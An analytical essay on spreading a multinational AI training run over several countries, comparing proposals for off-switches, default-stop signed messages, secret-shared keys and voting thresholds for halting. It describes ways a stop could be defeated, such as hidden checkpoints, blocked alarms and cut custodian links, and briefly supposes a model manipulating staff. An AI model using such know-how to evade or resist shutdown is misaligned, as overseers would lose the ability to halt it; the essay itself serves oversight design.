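# Making a multinational AI training run hard to seize and still possible to stop

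## Why spreading a training run over several countries protects it and may put it out of reach

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. For the most capable models, it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Governments that want to build such a model jointly can put all the chips in one member country, which is simpler, or spread them over several countries so that no member can seize the run. But spreading the chips also keeps any single government from shutting the run down, and it may leave everyone, including the members acting together, without a reliable way to stop it.

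### What a host state could take

A training run produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the chips adjust until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has all the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. Hardware breaks down often, so operators save the state of the run at intervals as checkpoints, from which training can resume. A data centre that takes part in the run is a site, and the country it is in is the host state.

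A frontier training run can still take place entirely within one country. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, where miles of fibre connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) across several buildings so that they work as a single machine. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there and plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs. A government that wanted to take over such a run would have everything it needed within its jurisdiction, including the chips, the power supply and the latest checkpoint. It could pass a law, get a court order against the operator or send the police. The operator might wipe the weights first, but it could not move the chips abroad.

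Concentrating a joint training run in one country makes the other members' money and their share of the model depend on the host's good faith. It also makes the run easy to stop. Lee and colleagues mention that a fault in a single machine can slow or stop an entire large job. The host can stop it for certain by cutting the power.

### How distant sites train one model

The usual method for spreading a run is data parallelism. Each site holds its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, and at intervals the copies are merged into one. In conventional training the merge comes after every step, which takes the very fast networks found inside a data centre. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets the copies work alone for much longer. Say that θ stands for the weights at the last merge. Each of M sites starts from θ, trains alone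 for H steps and arrives at its own weights θₘ. The coordinating software then averages the changes:

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ − θₘ)

It updates θ using Δ and momentum from earlier merges, then sends the result back to every site. Merging every H steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of H, and compression can cut it further.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the total saving in communication at up to a factor of 500, enough to train over ordinary internet connections. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of roughly 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained on GPUs on different continents. Its copies synchronised once every 38 minutes. Between synchronisations, a site needs nothing from the others, so cutting the cable at a border does not immediately stop the training on either side.

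Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that keeps training when some of the chips drop out. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model, and a small central program, the synchroniser, merges their work. Earlier versions had to wait for every learner, but this one goes ahead once a minimum number, K, have reported. In most of the experiments, K was one. The synchroniser gives any learner that hasn't reported a weight of zero in the merge. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

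*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) tested this by simulating a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that something broke more than once a minute. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could shrink when chips failed and grow again later. The resulting models were about equally good. The paper also reports a real run that trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

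Google built this to survive hardware failures, but the synchroniser also carries on with the remaining sites when a government orders one offline, just as it would if an electrical transformer had burnt out. A designer who wanted any single withdrawal to stop the run could set K to the full number of sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried eight out of eight on mixed hardware, and the share of time spent on useful work fell to 84% because fast learners had to wait for slow ones. That loss is modest, but requiring every site adds little security because K is a software setting that whoever runs the synchroniser can change.

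It is less certain how well these methods work at frontier scale. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run in the DiLoCo family, with 72.7 billion weights and 4.8×10²³ arithmetic operations. Rahman cites an estimate that GPT-5 used nearly 140 times as many operations. Companies have also trained much larger models across several data centres, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 according to Kryś and colleagues, but the distances between those data centres are not public. There is therefore good evidence for frontier training at more than one site and for smaller runs over slow, long-distance links, but a frontier run over such links would be an extrapolation from both.

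Companies have their own reasons to close that gap, mainly their need for electricity. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and the projections they cite reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing networks to join them across regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run. According to Rahman's summary, it would link 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. In about 100 days it could perform 5×10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4, the largest run at the time. A multinational project could use most of this engineering.

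Spreading a training run over several countries would make it somewhat less efficient. Rahman modelled a much harsher case, in which a developer hides from regulators by using many small sites, each with the computing power of 16 high-end chips and a consumer internet connection. Reaching 10²⁵ operations that way cost about three times as much as in one place. Most of the loss came from the number of copies of the model, because copies trained separately diverge, which makes their average less useful. In Rahman's model, two such sites kept about 80% of the value of their computation, and 101 sites kept about 26%. Three or four very large sites with good fibre connections should be near the 80% end of that range.

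### Distributed, decentralised and "shutdownability"

Kryś and colleagues separate two terms that policy writing often mixes up. Distributed training runs over distant sites with one entity in charge, as with GPT-4.5. Decentralised training pools machines from many contributors and has no central coordinator; INTELLECT-1 is their example, though they add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. (Epoch's 23-site run is distributed in this sense, whatever its title suggests.)

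Whether a run has a coordinator matters because the coordinator is a place to intervene. A run can have a technical coordinator, such as a server that every merge passes through, an organisational one, such as a body that assigns work to the machines, or both. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. Its machines would find one another, check one another's work and admit replacements when some dropped out.

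It is then no longer possible to switch off the training or use of a model that turns out to be misaligned or that people are misusing. The paper calls this option "shutdownability" and compares its loss with the case of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Running an open-weight model at scale still takes expensive chips in large clusters, and a government can intervene there. A peer-to-peer network would remove that last point of intervention too.

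A multinational project fits this scheme awkwardly. It counts as distributed because it has a coordinator, whose engineers could presumably stop the run from a console, but no single authority can order them to. The scheme links the loss of shutdownability to decentralised training, but split ownership can cause a good part of that loss in a technically ordinary run, though less than in a network that nobody operates.

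### Four parties who might want to stop a run

Those parties are a single host state, the members acting together, outside states relying on an agreement, and outside states using force. Suppose Canada, Norway and Japan share a training run with 90 days left. Each hosts a third of the chips and a full copy of the model, and the software needs only one site to continue.

Had the members put everything in Canada, the Canadian government could halt the run with one order, and could take it over almost as easily. With the run split, it can switch off only its own third. Norway and Japan carry on and finish in about 135 days instead of 90. If Canada seizes its site and tries to finish alone, it needs about 270 days, twice as long as the two members it has betrayed. (These figures ignore the small losses from merging.)

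Splitting the run by data parallelism keeps a single host from seizing all the computing power, but the Canadian site still holds the whole model as of the last merge. With six days of training left, Canada would need only 18 days to finish alone, and once the run ends it has the finished weights. The split therefore protects the run best at the start, when the model is least valuable.

The members could divide the model so that no site holds all of its layers. This is called pipeline parallelism, and Rahman models it for a different purpose, which is fitting large models into small sites. The sites then have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, compressed to fit the link. This exchange alone reduces efficiency to about 56% when the model is cut into eight stages, on pessimistic assumptions about compression. Dividing the model also changes who can stop the run, because if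 each country holds a third of the layers and nobody has a spare copy, any one of them can halt training by leaving.

As long as the three governments agree, they can stop the run by each ordering its own site to shut down. But if Norway then changes its mind, it can resume training with its third of the chips, and the other two have no police there to stop it. Unless the members have built in off-switches that work without the host's help, a joint decision to stop the run needs every host to comply, whereas a run located entirely in Canada would need only Canada to.

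Outside states that want to stop the run also have to deal with more governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that verification is easier when computing power is centralised, because fewer governments have to take part. If the run is split across three countries, a pause agreement that binds only Canada and Japan leaves a third of it going in Norway. Scher and Thiergart also advise inspectors to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. Three declared sites of frontier size would be hard to hide because of their power draw and physical footprint, but many small data centres could together form an undeclared fourth.

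The remaining way to stop the run is by force. A single campus in Canada is one target in one country. If the run is spread over Canada, Japan and Norway, an attacker who destroys the Canadian and Japanese sites has attacked two states, and the Norwegian site keeps training. Google's tests are worrying in this respect, since Douillard reports that training continued after entire learner units were lost and that the units rejoined when they recovered. An attack would be more severe than the hardware failures in those tests, because it would also hit cables, power and staff. Still, to end the run for good, an attacker has to reach every site that can train and every checkpoint that could restart it.

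The members wanted only one of these effects. They split the run to weaken the single host, and they presumably want to keep their own joint power to halt it. They may well disagree about whether outsiders should also keep the power to halt it. That is a political question, and a designer who doesn't raise it will decide it by default.

### Halting, ending and preventing a restart

A temporary halt stops training at every site and keeps the checkpoints, so that the run can resume once the members have, say, looked into an alarming test result. Until then, the chips sit idle and the run is delayed. A permanent halt is a decision not to resume. On the day it takes effect, it looks the same as a temporary halt, with the chips idle and the checkpoints still on disk, and differs only in what the governments have promised.

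A bar on restarting removes the means to resume the run. The members might delete or lock every checkpoint, disable the chips, or do both. This is much harder to achieve than a halt, because one surviving checkpoint is enough to resume training. In Google's system, a returning learner copies the current state from another learner. A host with one hidden copy could use it in much the same way to bring back every site willing to rejoin, and a host that says it has deleted its copies cannot easily prove that there were no others. Even after complete deletion, some or all of the members could use the remaining chips and know-how to start again from nothing. They would lose the time already spent training, which is very little early in a run and a lot near its end.

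## Decide who has the right to halt: what the proposals for a multinational AI project say

A host state can switch off only its own site, so a joint project's founding treaty has to settle who may halt the whole run, how many votes that takes, what physically enforces the order, and who may restart the run. Researchers have published several designs for such a project since 2023, and most leave at least one of these points open.

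### "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The note models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its author presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it includes a draft treaty in plain English, so readers can check whether the rules work.

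Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside it and hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

Votes are allocated according to equity. The United States gets 52%, and the eight other founders share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that stay out of frontier training, get 10% whether or not they join. Later members, which may include companies, can buy the remaining 23%. Companies share in the profits but have no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

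The project would have two safeguards in case the United States takes over the data centres once it has AGI. The sites would have off-switches that the leadership of every founding member can access. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six out of nine) agree.

Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly partly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and the note's author thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Yet pausing is not on the list of major decisions. The draft treaty's version has nine entries, including which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether to amend the treaty, but not whether to start or stop a training run. An ordinary majority would therefore seem to decide,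 and the United States has one by itself. It could pause the run or keep it going even if every other member objected.

This may be deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the series that includes this note, proposes giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. Another note in the series proposes that the United States, again, pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses certain capability thresholds, to give governments time to draft treaties.

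Two provisions of the draft treaty might give the allies more of a say. The first makes "enforcement" of the project's agreements a major decision. This is presumably aimed at members that break the rules, but a government could argue that it also covers a training run that breaks the project's own safety commitments. The second requires the project to adopt, with two thirds of the votes, a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards as its models become more capable. The founders could write conditions for halting into that policy, so that a later halt would not need a new vote. However, the draft does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

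The rules for using the off-switches are even less settled. The wording would fit any stop threshold, meaning the number of custodians who together can halt training, from one to all nine founders. If each founder can act alone, New Zealand can shut down every site in the United States. If all nine must act together, the United States can block the use of switches meant to restrain it. The draft treaty has no clause on the switches or on dividing the key to the weights.

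The forum version of the note *My favourite version of an international AGI project* says in a footnote that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept such switches. It suggests a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy them at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. Each founder could then threaten the others but could hardly pause the project, because destroyed chips can't resume work after a reassuring test result and the other eight founders' chips would keep running.

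Dividing the key doesn't stop a run either, because the chips need the weights in usable form while they train, but it could make a halted run harder to resume. The forum version suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key so that any chosen number of parts can rebuild it. If the project encrypted its checkpoints this way during a halt, six founders would have to agree before training could resume from them, even though an ordinary majority could formally order the resumption. Forethought does not discuss checkpoints, so a designer would have to add this.

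### Who has two thirds of the votes?

On a first reading, the United States needs nearly all its co-founders to pass a major decision. Its 52% and their 15% make 67%, a third of a percentage point above two thirds. If the eight co-founders split their share equally, each would have 1.875%, and one dissenter would lower the total to about 65.1%. The United States would then need votes from later members.

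But this counts every share as a vote. Companies don't vote, and the project sells the 23% in stages, so at the start nobody holds it. It is also doubtful whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive. If only voting shares count, the American share of the vote is

52 / (67 + v)

where v is the percentage of the equity that voting governments outside the founding nine hold. The United States has two thirds of the votes by itself for as long as v is 11 or less. On the first day, v is at most 10. The American share is then somewhere between 67.5% and 77.6%, enough to take every major decision without a single ally, and it would stay above two thirds if companies bought enough of the 23%. The note's summary speaks of 52% of the votes where the details speak of 52% of the equity.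 Perhaps the author means to hold the voting share at that level, but the draft has no rule that would do it.

The allies' real protection is therefore the second test, which requires six of the nine founders to agree. That test appears in the body of the note but not in the draft treaty. Negotiators who worked from the draft could unknowingly give the United States sole control of the major decisions.

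However the votes are counted, the other members can't pass a pause over American objections, because they never have more than 48% of the vote. They can shut down their own sites, which hold half the computing power, but they would need the off-switches to halt the American half.

### How the real Intelsat voted

Intelsat's members dealt with a similar imbalance. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, based on its expected use of the network, and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches,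 the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. Governors represented the members on Intelsat's board. Under the article on voting, as published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, they were to aim for unanimity. If they couldn't reach it, a substantive decision could pass with the votes of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the voting power, or all but three of the governors, however little voting power they held. With 40%, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three allies to block the second.

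The second route, approval by all but three members, would suit a halt. With nine founders, six governments could order a pause even if the United States voted against it. Forethought borrows Intelsat's weighted voting for its AGI project but not this exception.

Intelsat also had a procedure for disputes over which voting rule applied. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors present, each with one vote, could overrule the chairman. An AI project would need a similar procedure, since its members are bound to disagree about whether a pause, or a refusal to pause, is a day-to-day matter.

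Intelsat is a misleading guide in one respect. Its important votes were mostly about doing something new, such as launching a satellite or signing a contract, so high thresholds protected the smaller members: if a vote failed, nothing happened. But if a vote to pause a training run fails, the run continues. If the founders added pausing to Forethought's list of major decisions, which omits it, a pause would take two thirds of the votes instead of half, and the United States could still block it. The allies would be no better off, and an American government that wanted to stop might then need their consent.

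Negotiators could easily make the mistake of applying the strictest voting rules to a decision to halt. *Lit review of some international organisations* finds that these rules usually cover money, security or amendments, and halting an expensive frontier run involves both money and security. To protect the smaller members, the treaty should apply the strict rules to continuing instead, so that training goes past a certain date or amount of computation only if enough members vote for it.

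### Giving a minority the power to stop

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at one or a few sites under a new international organisation. Member states could stop that organisation by triggering remote off-switches on the hardware if a set share of them agreed. The proposal uses around 30% as an illustration but allows for a higher share, possibly more than half. The threshold is meant to prevent any coalition from shielding a dangerous project by refusing to act, and to prevent a handful of states from abusing the switches.

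The strategy appears to count members rather than weighted votes, so the number needed to order a halt depends on the size of the project. In a project with 30 members, nine could order a halt. With nine founders, three could, and in the three-country project of Canada, Norway and Japan, any one government could. A percentage that suits a worldwide body may be far too low for a small group.

The organisation could also act against misuse by cutting off a member's access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in grave cases to computing power in general. Harsher measures require broader agreement, whereas a minority can impose a pause. As a last resort, individual states could attack the sites. The strategy has no clear rule for ending a pause. If an ordinary majority can restart the run the next morning, the minority can delay it by only a day. If the minority must consent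 first, 30% of the members can block the whole project indefinitely.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) builds its model around a company rather than an intergovernmental project. Investors worldwide, including foreign governments, would buy shares in an AGI developer, probably an American one. The shares might come in classes with one, ten or a thousand votes per share, and no country could own more than a set limit, such as 20%. The host government would promise not to expropriate the company, but it would keep its ordinary power to regulate and could halt development of more advanced models until they met its safety and security standards.

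An appendix on protecting investors describes a different kind of power for foreign governments. Each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the American data centres at intervals. The data centres run only while at least N of these messages keep arriving. Under this default-stop design, training ends unless consent is renewed, so nobody has to press a switch or send a stop order that a hostile host could block. In Bostrom's example, no country can stop the data centres alone, but any two thirds of them can. With nine key-holding countries, N would be four, so if six stopped sending messages, only three would arrive and the data centres would stop.

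The purpose is to discourage the American government from seizing the company. The countries would halt the data centres until satisfied that their contractual rights were respected, and could then restart them by sending the messages again. The mechanism would work just as well for a coalition worried about safety, though two thirds is a high threshold for a safety stop. Bostrom would like a significant portion of the company's data centres to be abroad, where the United States can't seize them, but describes the message system only for data centres on American soil. In a run spread over several countries, the foreign sites could therefore carry on if the key-holders stopped sending messages. A safety order from the American government might not stop them either.

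### MAGIC and the bridge powers

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It would make a single, highly secure facility the only place in the world where anyone could train advanced AI. The consortium would start with models at the level of GPT-4, the largest in use at the time, and look for safer ways to build them before moving on to anything more capable. Staff would have methods to abort training if they saw signs of dangerous capabilities. If the consortium could not prove its systems safe, it would stop building until there was new evidence.

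This standard is strict, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and name no official or committee that would abort a run or declare a system safe. They deliberately left out detailed legal rules because they wanted to sketch a goal and let others work out how to reach it. *Taking control* (2023), a related policy paper, would let innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe and beneficial, but it does not specify which leaders, which experts or what happens when they disagree.

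If there were a single facility and no rule about who can halt training, the host state would in practice decide. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a geopolitically neutral site, which may make a takeover less likely. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. A decision to stop would then have to reach every laboratory, and the treaty would have to specify who makes it.

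*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a more recent plan, is mostly concerned with avoiding delay. It is meant for what it calls AI bridge powers, mid-sized economies that have talent and computing power but can't keep up with the United States and China on their own. These countries would pool their resources in a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, and could link data centres across borders for the largest training runs. Governance would be "agile and streamlined". Member states would oversee the partnership, while its appointed leaders would be free to run it without the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects.

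The blueprint has no rule for halting a run and no voting rules. Abecassis and colleagues leave such choices to the founding members, which is reasonable in a short memo meant to persuade governments that the project is possible. They do discuss how a foreign supplier might stop a run by cutting off the partnership's access to computing power. They count this as a vulnerability and advise members to rely as little as possible on data centres that foreigners own or host. That advice makes sense for countries afraid of coercion, but it would also remove one of the few ways outsiders could stop the project. Without other rules, the appointed leadership would presumably decide whether to pause.

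### How one country might do it

Halting rules can be much more detailed when only one government is involved. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a single, hypothetical AGI project run by the United States alone, and proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run. The employee would tell a designated contact, who would carry out the halt without asking anyone else. More senior staff would take turns as the contact and, while on duty, stay away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.

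A junior employee can't stop the project for long, though. Within an hour, the staff who called the halt might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat looks credible, the matter goes within a few more hours to a senior official of the executive branch and to the Board, a panel of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The Board makes the final decision on whether to resume after the technical teams present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

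The President can also order a halt alone, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off-switch, so the President's order has to go through the same contact. Except in emergencies, the project needs approval from a supermajority of the Board before training starts, after its main phase, before staff use the model internally and before the model gets access to further systems. If the Board can't agree, the project stays at its current stage. The smaller members of an international project would want this arrangement, although Hastings-Woodhouse designed it for a single state.

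An international project could copy several of these rules. Nine governments could give every engineer the right to stop a run for an hour without giving up any of their powers, yet none of the multinational designs includes such a right. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse it and mentions a weaker version, in which staff may only request a pause and the compliance or risk team quickly reviews the request. Sabotage would worry an international project more, since some of its staff might feel loyal to a government that wanted the run delayed. The one-hour limit would keep such delays short, provided the same person can't call one halt after another.

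The isolated data centre is harder to copy because sites that train one model together each need a connection to the outside. Off-switches that work from abroad and Bostrom's signed messages need one too. The network's designers have to let those signals in while keeping intruders out.

The table compares the proposals' rules on halting. Only the blueprint has no provision for it. MAGIC would require halts but does not specify who would order them, and Forethought's plan includes off-switches but no rule for using them.

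| Proposal | Who may halt | Votes needed | Physical means | Who may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Not stated; by default, whoever has an ordinary majority | More than half, which the United States has alone | Off-switches that all nine founders can access; number needed not stated | Not stated; six of nine founders if the divided key also locks the checkpoints |
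| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | The organisation, or a minority of member states | About 30% of members, possibly more | Remote off-switches; attack as a last resort | Not stated |
| Bostrom, Open Global Investment | The host government; foreign countries that hold keys | None for the host; two thirds of the key-holders, for example | Law; signed messages without which American data centres stop | The host, for its own orders; the key-holders, by sending messages again |
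| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC | Not stated | Not stated | Unspecified methods to abort training | Not stated; new evidence of safety is the condition |
| Abecassis and colleagues, bridge-power blueprint | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, United States only | Any technical employee; the President | None at first; senior approval for longer halts | A designated contact inside the project | The Board, after a safety case |

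## Set how many must agree to continue and how many can stop

Any rule on how many custodians must agree to a step also determines how many can block it. Forethought proposes letting any six of nine founders decrypt the weights, so four who refuse can keep them locked. If a training run needs the custodians' consent to continue, a designer can make it both harder to seize and easier to stop by requiring more of them to agree.

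### One number for both thresholds

Suppose that n custodians share a run with a default-stop design, and that at least k of them must renew their consent every week. Anyone who wants to take over the run and keep it going against the others' will needs k custodians. Anyone who wants to halt it needs only enough custodians to leave fewer than k consenting:

stop threshold = n − k + 1

With nine custodians and a continue threshold of five, it takes five to seize the run and five to halt it. If the treaty raises that threshold to seven, it takes seven to seize the run and three to halt it. Bostrom's example has a continue threshold of four and a stop threshold of six, which makes the run easier to seize and harder to halt.

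A high k makes accidental and malicious halts more likely. If each custodian has a 1% chance of missing a given week's renewal because of a broken link or an administrative error at a ministry, a run that needs all nine custodians to renew will stop about once every twelve weeks. A run that needs only six will practically never stop for this reason.

Some custodians may also collude. If up to f of them might, k has to be at least f + 1 to keep them from seizing the run, and at most n − f to keep them from stopping it without good reason. With nine custodians and four colluders, only k = 5 meets both conditions. With five colluders, no value does, and the designer has to choose which abuse to tolerate. A false halt usually delays the run, while nobody can take a finished model back from a government that has seized it, so k should probably be above the middle of the range from 1 to n. It should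 always be more than half of n, because otherwise two separate groups could each reach k and continue rival copies of the run.

None of this works if training continues by default and stopping it takes a vote. When stopping takes q of n votes, n − q + 1 custodians can keep the run going by refusing to vote for a halt. If negotiators copied Intelsat's strict majorities and raised q from five to seven among nine custodians, the run would be harder to halt, and three custodians instead of five would be enough to keep it going against the others' will.

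They could set q low instead. If all nine custodians answer, a rule that stops the run when four object gives the same result as one that needs six to consent. The two rules differ when some custodians don't answer. Suppose five want to continue, two want to stop, and nothing arrives from the other two. Under the default-stop rule, training ends because only five of the required six consented. Under the other rule, training continues because only two of the required four objected. A host that wants to keep the chips running can therefore benefit from cutting the other custodians' communication lines if silence counts as consent, but not if it counts as refusal.

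For the same reason, the treaty should state k as a fixed number, not as a share of the custodians present. If two of nine seats are empty and k stays at six, six of the remaining seven custodians must agree to continue, so any two of them can halt the run. If k is instead two thirds of those present, five are enough, and a group that wants to seize the run can reduce the number it needs by keeping seats empty.

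### How a key can need six of nine holders

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to enforce a threshold with arithmetic alone. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve whose equation has k coefficients. Shamir's method hides the secret where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each custodian a different point elsewhere on the curve.

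Suppose again that the countries are Canada, Norway and Japan, and that any two of them can rebuild the key, which is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Canada gets 1, Norway gets 6 and Japan gets 0. When Canada and Norway meet, they can work out that the slope is 5, because their x values are one apart and their numbers differ by 5. They subtract 5 from Canada's number to get −4, then add 11 to get the key, 7. Canada alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 10 there is exactly one slope that would have given it a 1. Real systems use a prime number dozens of digits long instead of 11.

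For a threshold of six out of nine, the computer picks five random coefficients instead of one. Any six custodians can then rebuild the key and any five learn nothing about it, so four can block recovery of the key by withholding their shares. If four lose their shares, a locked checkpoint stays locked permanently. Backups reduce that risk, but each one is another copy a thief could steal.

The method suits a single decision, such as unlocking a checkpoint after a halt. Once six custodians have assembled the key, whoever holds it can copy it and no longer needs their agreement, so weekly consent requires an approval that expires. Cryptographers later developed threshold signatures, which let k custodians jointly sign a message without assembling the key. A site could require a newly signed and dated message each week. Custodians should also generate the key jointly, because an official who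 creates it alone and hands out the shares has seen the whole key.

### Nine custodians and a real danger

To choose k, a designer has to guess how often custodians will overlook a danger and how often they will misuse their power to stop. Suppose that each of nine custodians recognises a real danger with probability 0.6 and that each misuses the switch with probability 2% a year, all independently of one another. The chance that at least s of them act is

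P = Σ C(9, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = s to 9

where p is 0.6 for a real danger and 0.02 for misuse, and C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j custodians out of nine.

| Stop threshold | Continue threshold | Chance of a halt in a real danger | Chance of a false halt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99.97% | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 97.5% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 6 | 90% | 0.002% |
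| 5 | 5 | 73% | 0.00004% |
| 6 | 4 | 48% | under 0.000001% |

The last column is too pessimistic for every threshold above one, because it counts misuses in the same year as if they had happened together.

A stop threshold of four, which goes with a six-of-nine rule, seems worse than a threshold of three. If the run has a 10% chance each year of becoming truly dangerous, moving from three to four adds about 0.74 percentage points a year to the chance of a missed danger and takes only 0.06 points off the chance of a false halt. That would be a good trade only if a false halt did more than twelve times as much harm as a missed danger, and it's hard to think of a case where it would.

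Going lower is a closer call. A threshold of two beats three if a missed danger is more than about six times as costly as a false halt, and one beats two if it is more than about 430 times as costly. If the danger is a catastrophe and a false halt lasts a few days, two seems right and one is not absurd. (A threshold of one also gives every custodian a veto it can bargain with, which is a separate problem.)

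Nobody has data to estimate the 0.6 or the 2%, but small errors in them matter less than the assumption that custodians judge independently. The custodians will probably all read the same test results from the same engineers. Suppose that half of all dangers are obvious, so that each custodian recognises them with probability 0.9, and half are obscure, with a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the chance of a halt with a stop threshold of four falls from 90% to about 64%, because four custodians rarely recognise the same obscure danger. With a threshold of one, it falls only to 98%. Shared information is therefore another reason to set a low stop threshold, and to give some custodians their own inspectors.

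Allies who act as a bloc do more damage. Five of Forethought's nine founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through Five Eyes. Suppose these five act as one, again with a 0.6 probability of recognising a real danger, while the other four remain independent. With a stop threshold of four, either the bloc or all four outsiders together can halt the run. The chance of a halt in a real danger drops to 65%. The chance of a false halt rises to 2% a year, about a thousand times the figure in the table, because one bad decision by the bloc is enough to cause it. The bloc also needs only one partner to seize the run.

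Adjusting k doesn't help much here, because no value of k guards against both abuses when five of the nine members form a bloc. A better remedy is to count the groups separately. If training needs the consent of at least three of the five allies and at least three of the four outsiders, the bloc can't seize the run without the help of three outsiders, and any two outsiders can halt it. The chance of a halt in a real danger rises to 93%, while false halts rise only from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. But the treaty's drafters have to name the blocs in advance, and governments may object to being classed as another country's satellite.

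### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

Diplomats have already written a rule of this kind. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and Russia or China could veto it. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them.

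The procedure, as described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), starts when a participant in the deal considers another to be in "significant non-performance". The complaining participant goes to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle the complaint. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution by the deadline, the old sanctions return automatically.

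Continuing the relief thus took nine votes and no veto. Any seven members could end it by withholding their votes (n = 15 and k = 9 in the formula), and any of the five permanent members could end it alone. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme brings attention*). The idea had a modest precedent in the Council's sanctions committees, which normally decide by consensus. To avoid paralysis, a few of them have treated a proposal as adopted unless all members reject it.

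The relief did not need regular renewal, though. It continued by default until one participant complained, and then stopping became the default. A training run could work the same way. Any custodian could raise an alarm, and training would then end at a set time unless six of nine voted to continue. A missed renewal would no longer halt training when nobody had raised an alarm. But a hostile host could keep the run going by blocking the alarm.

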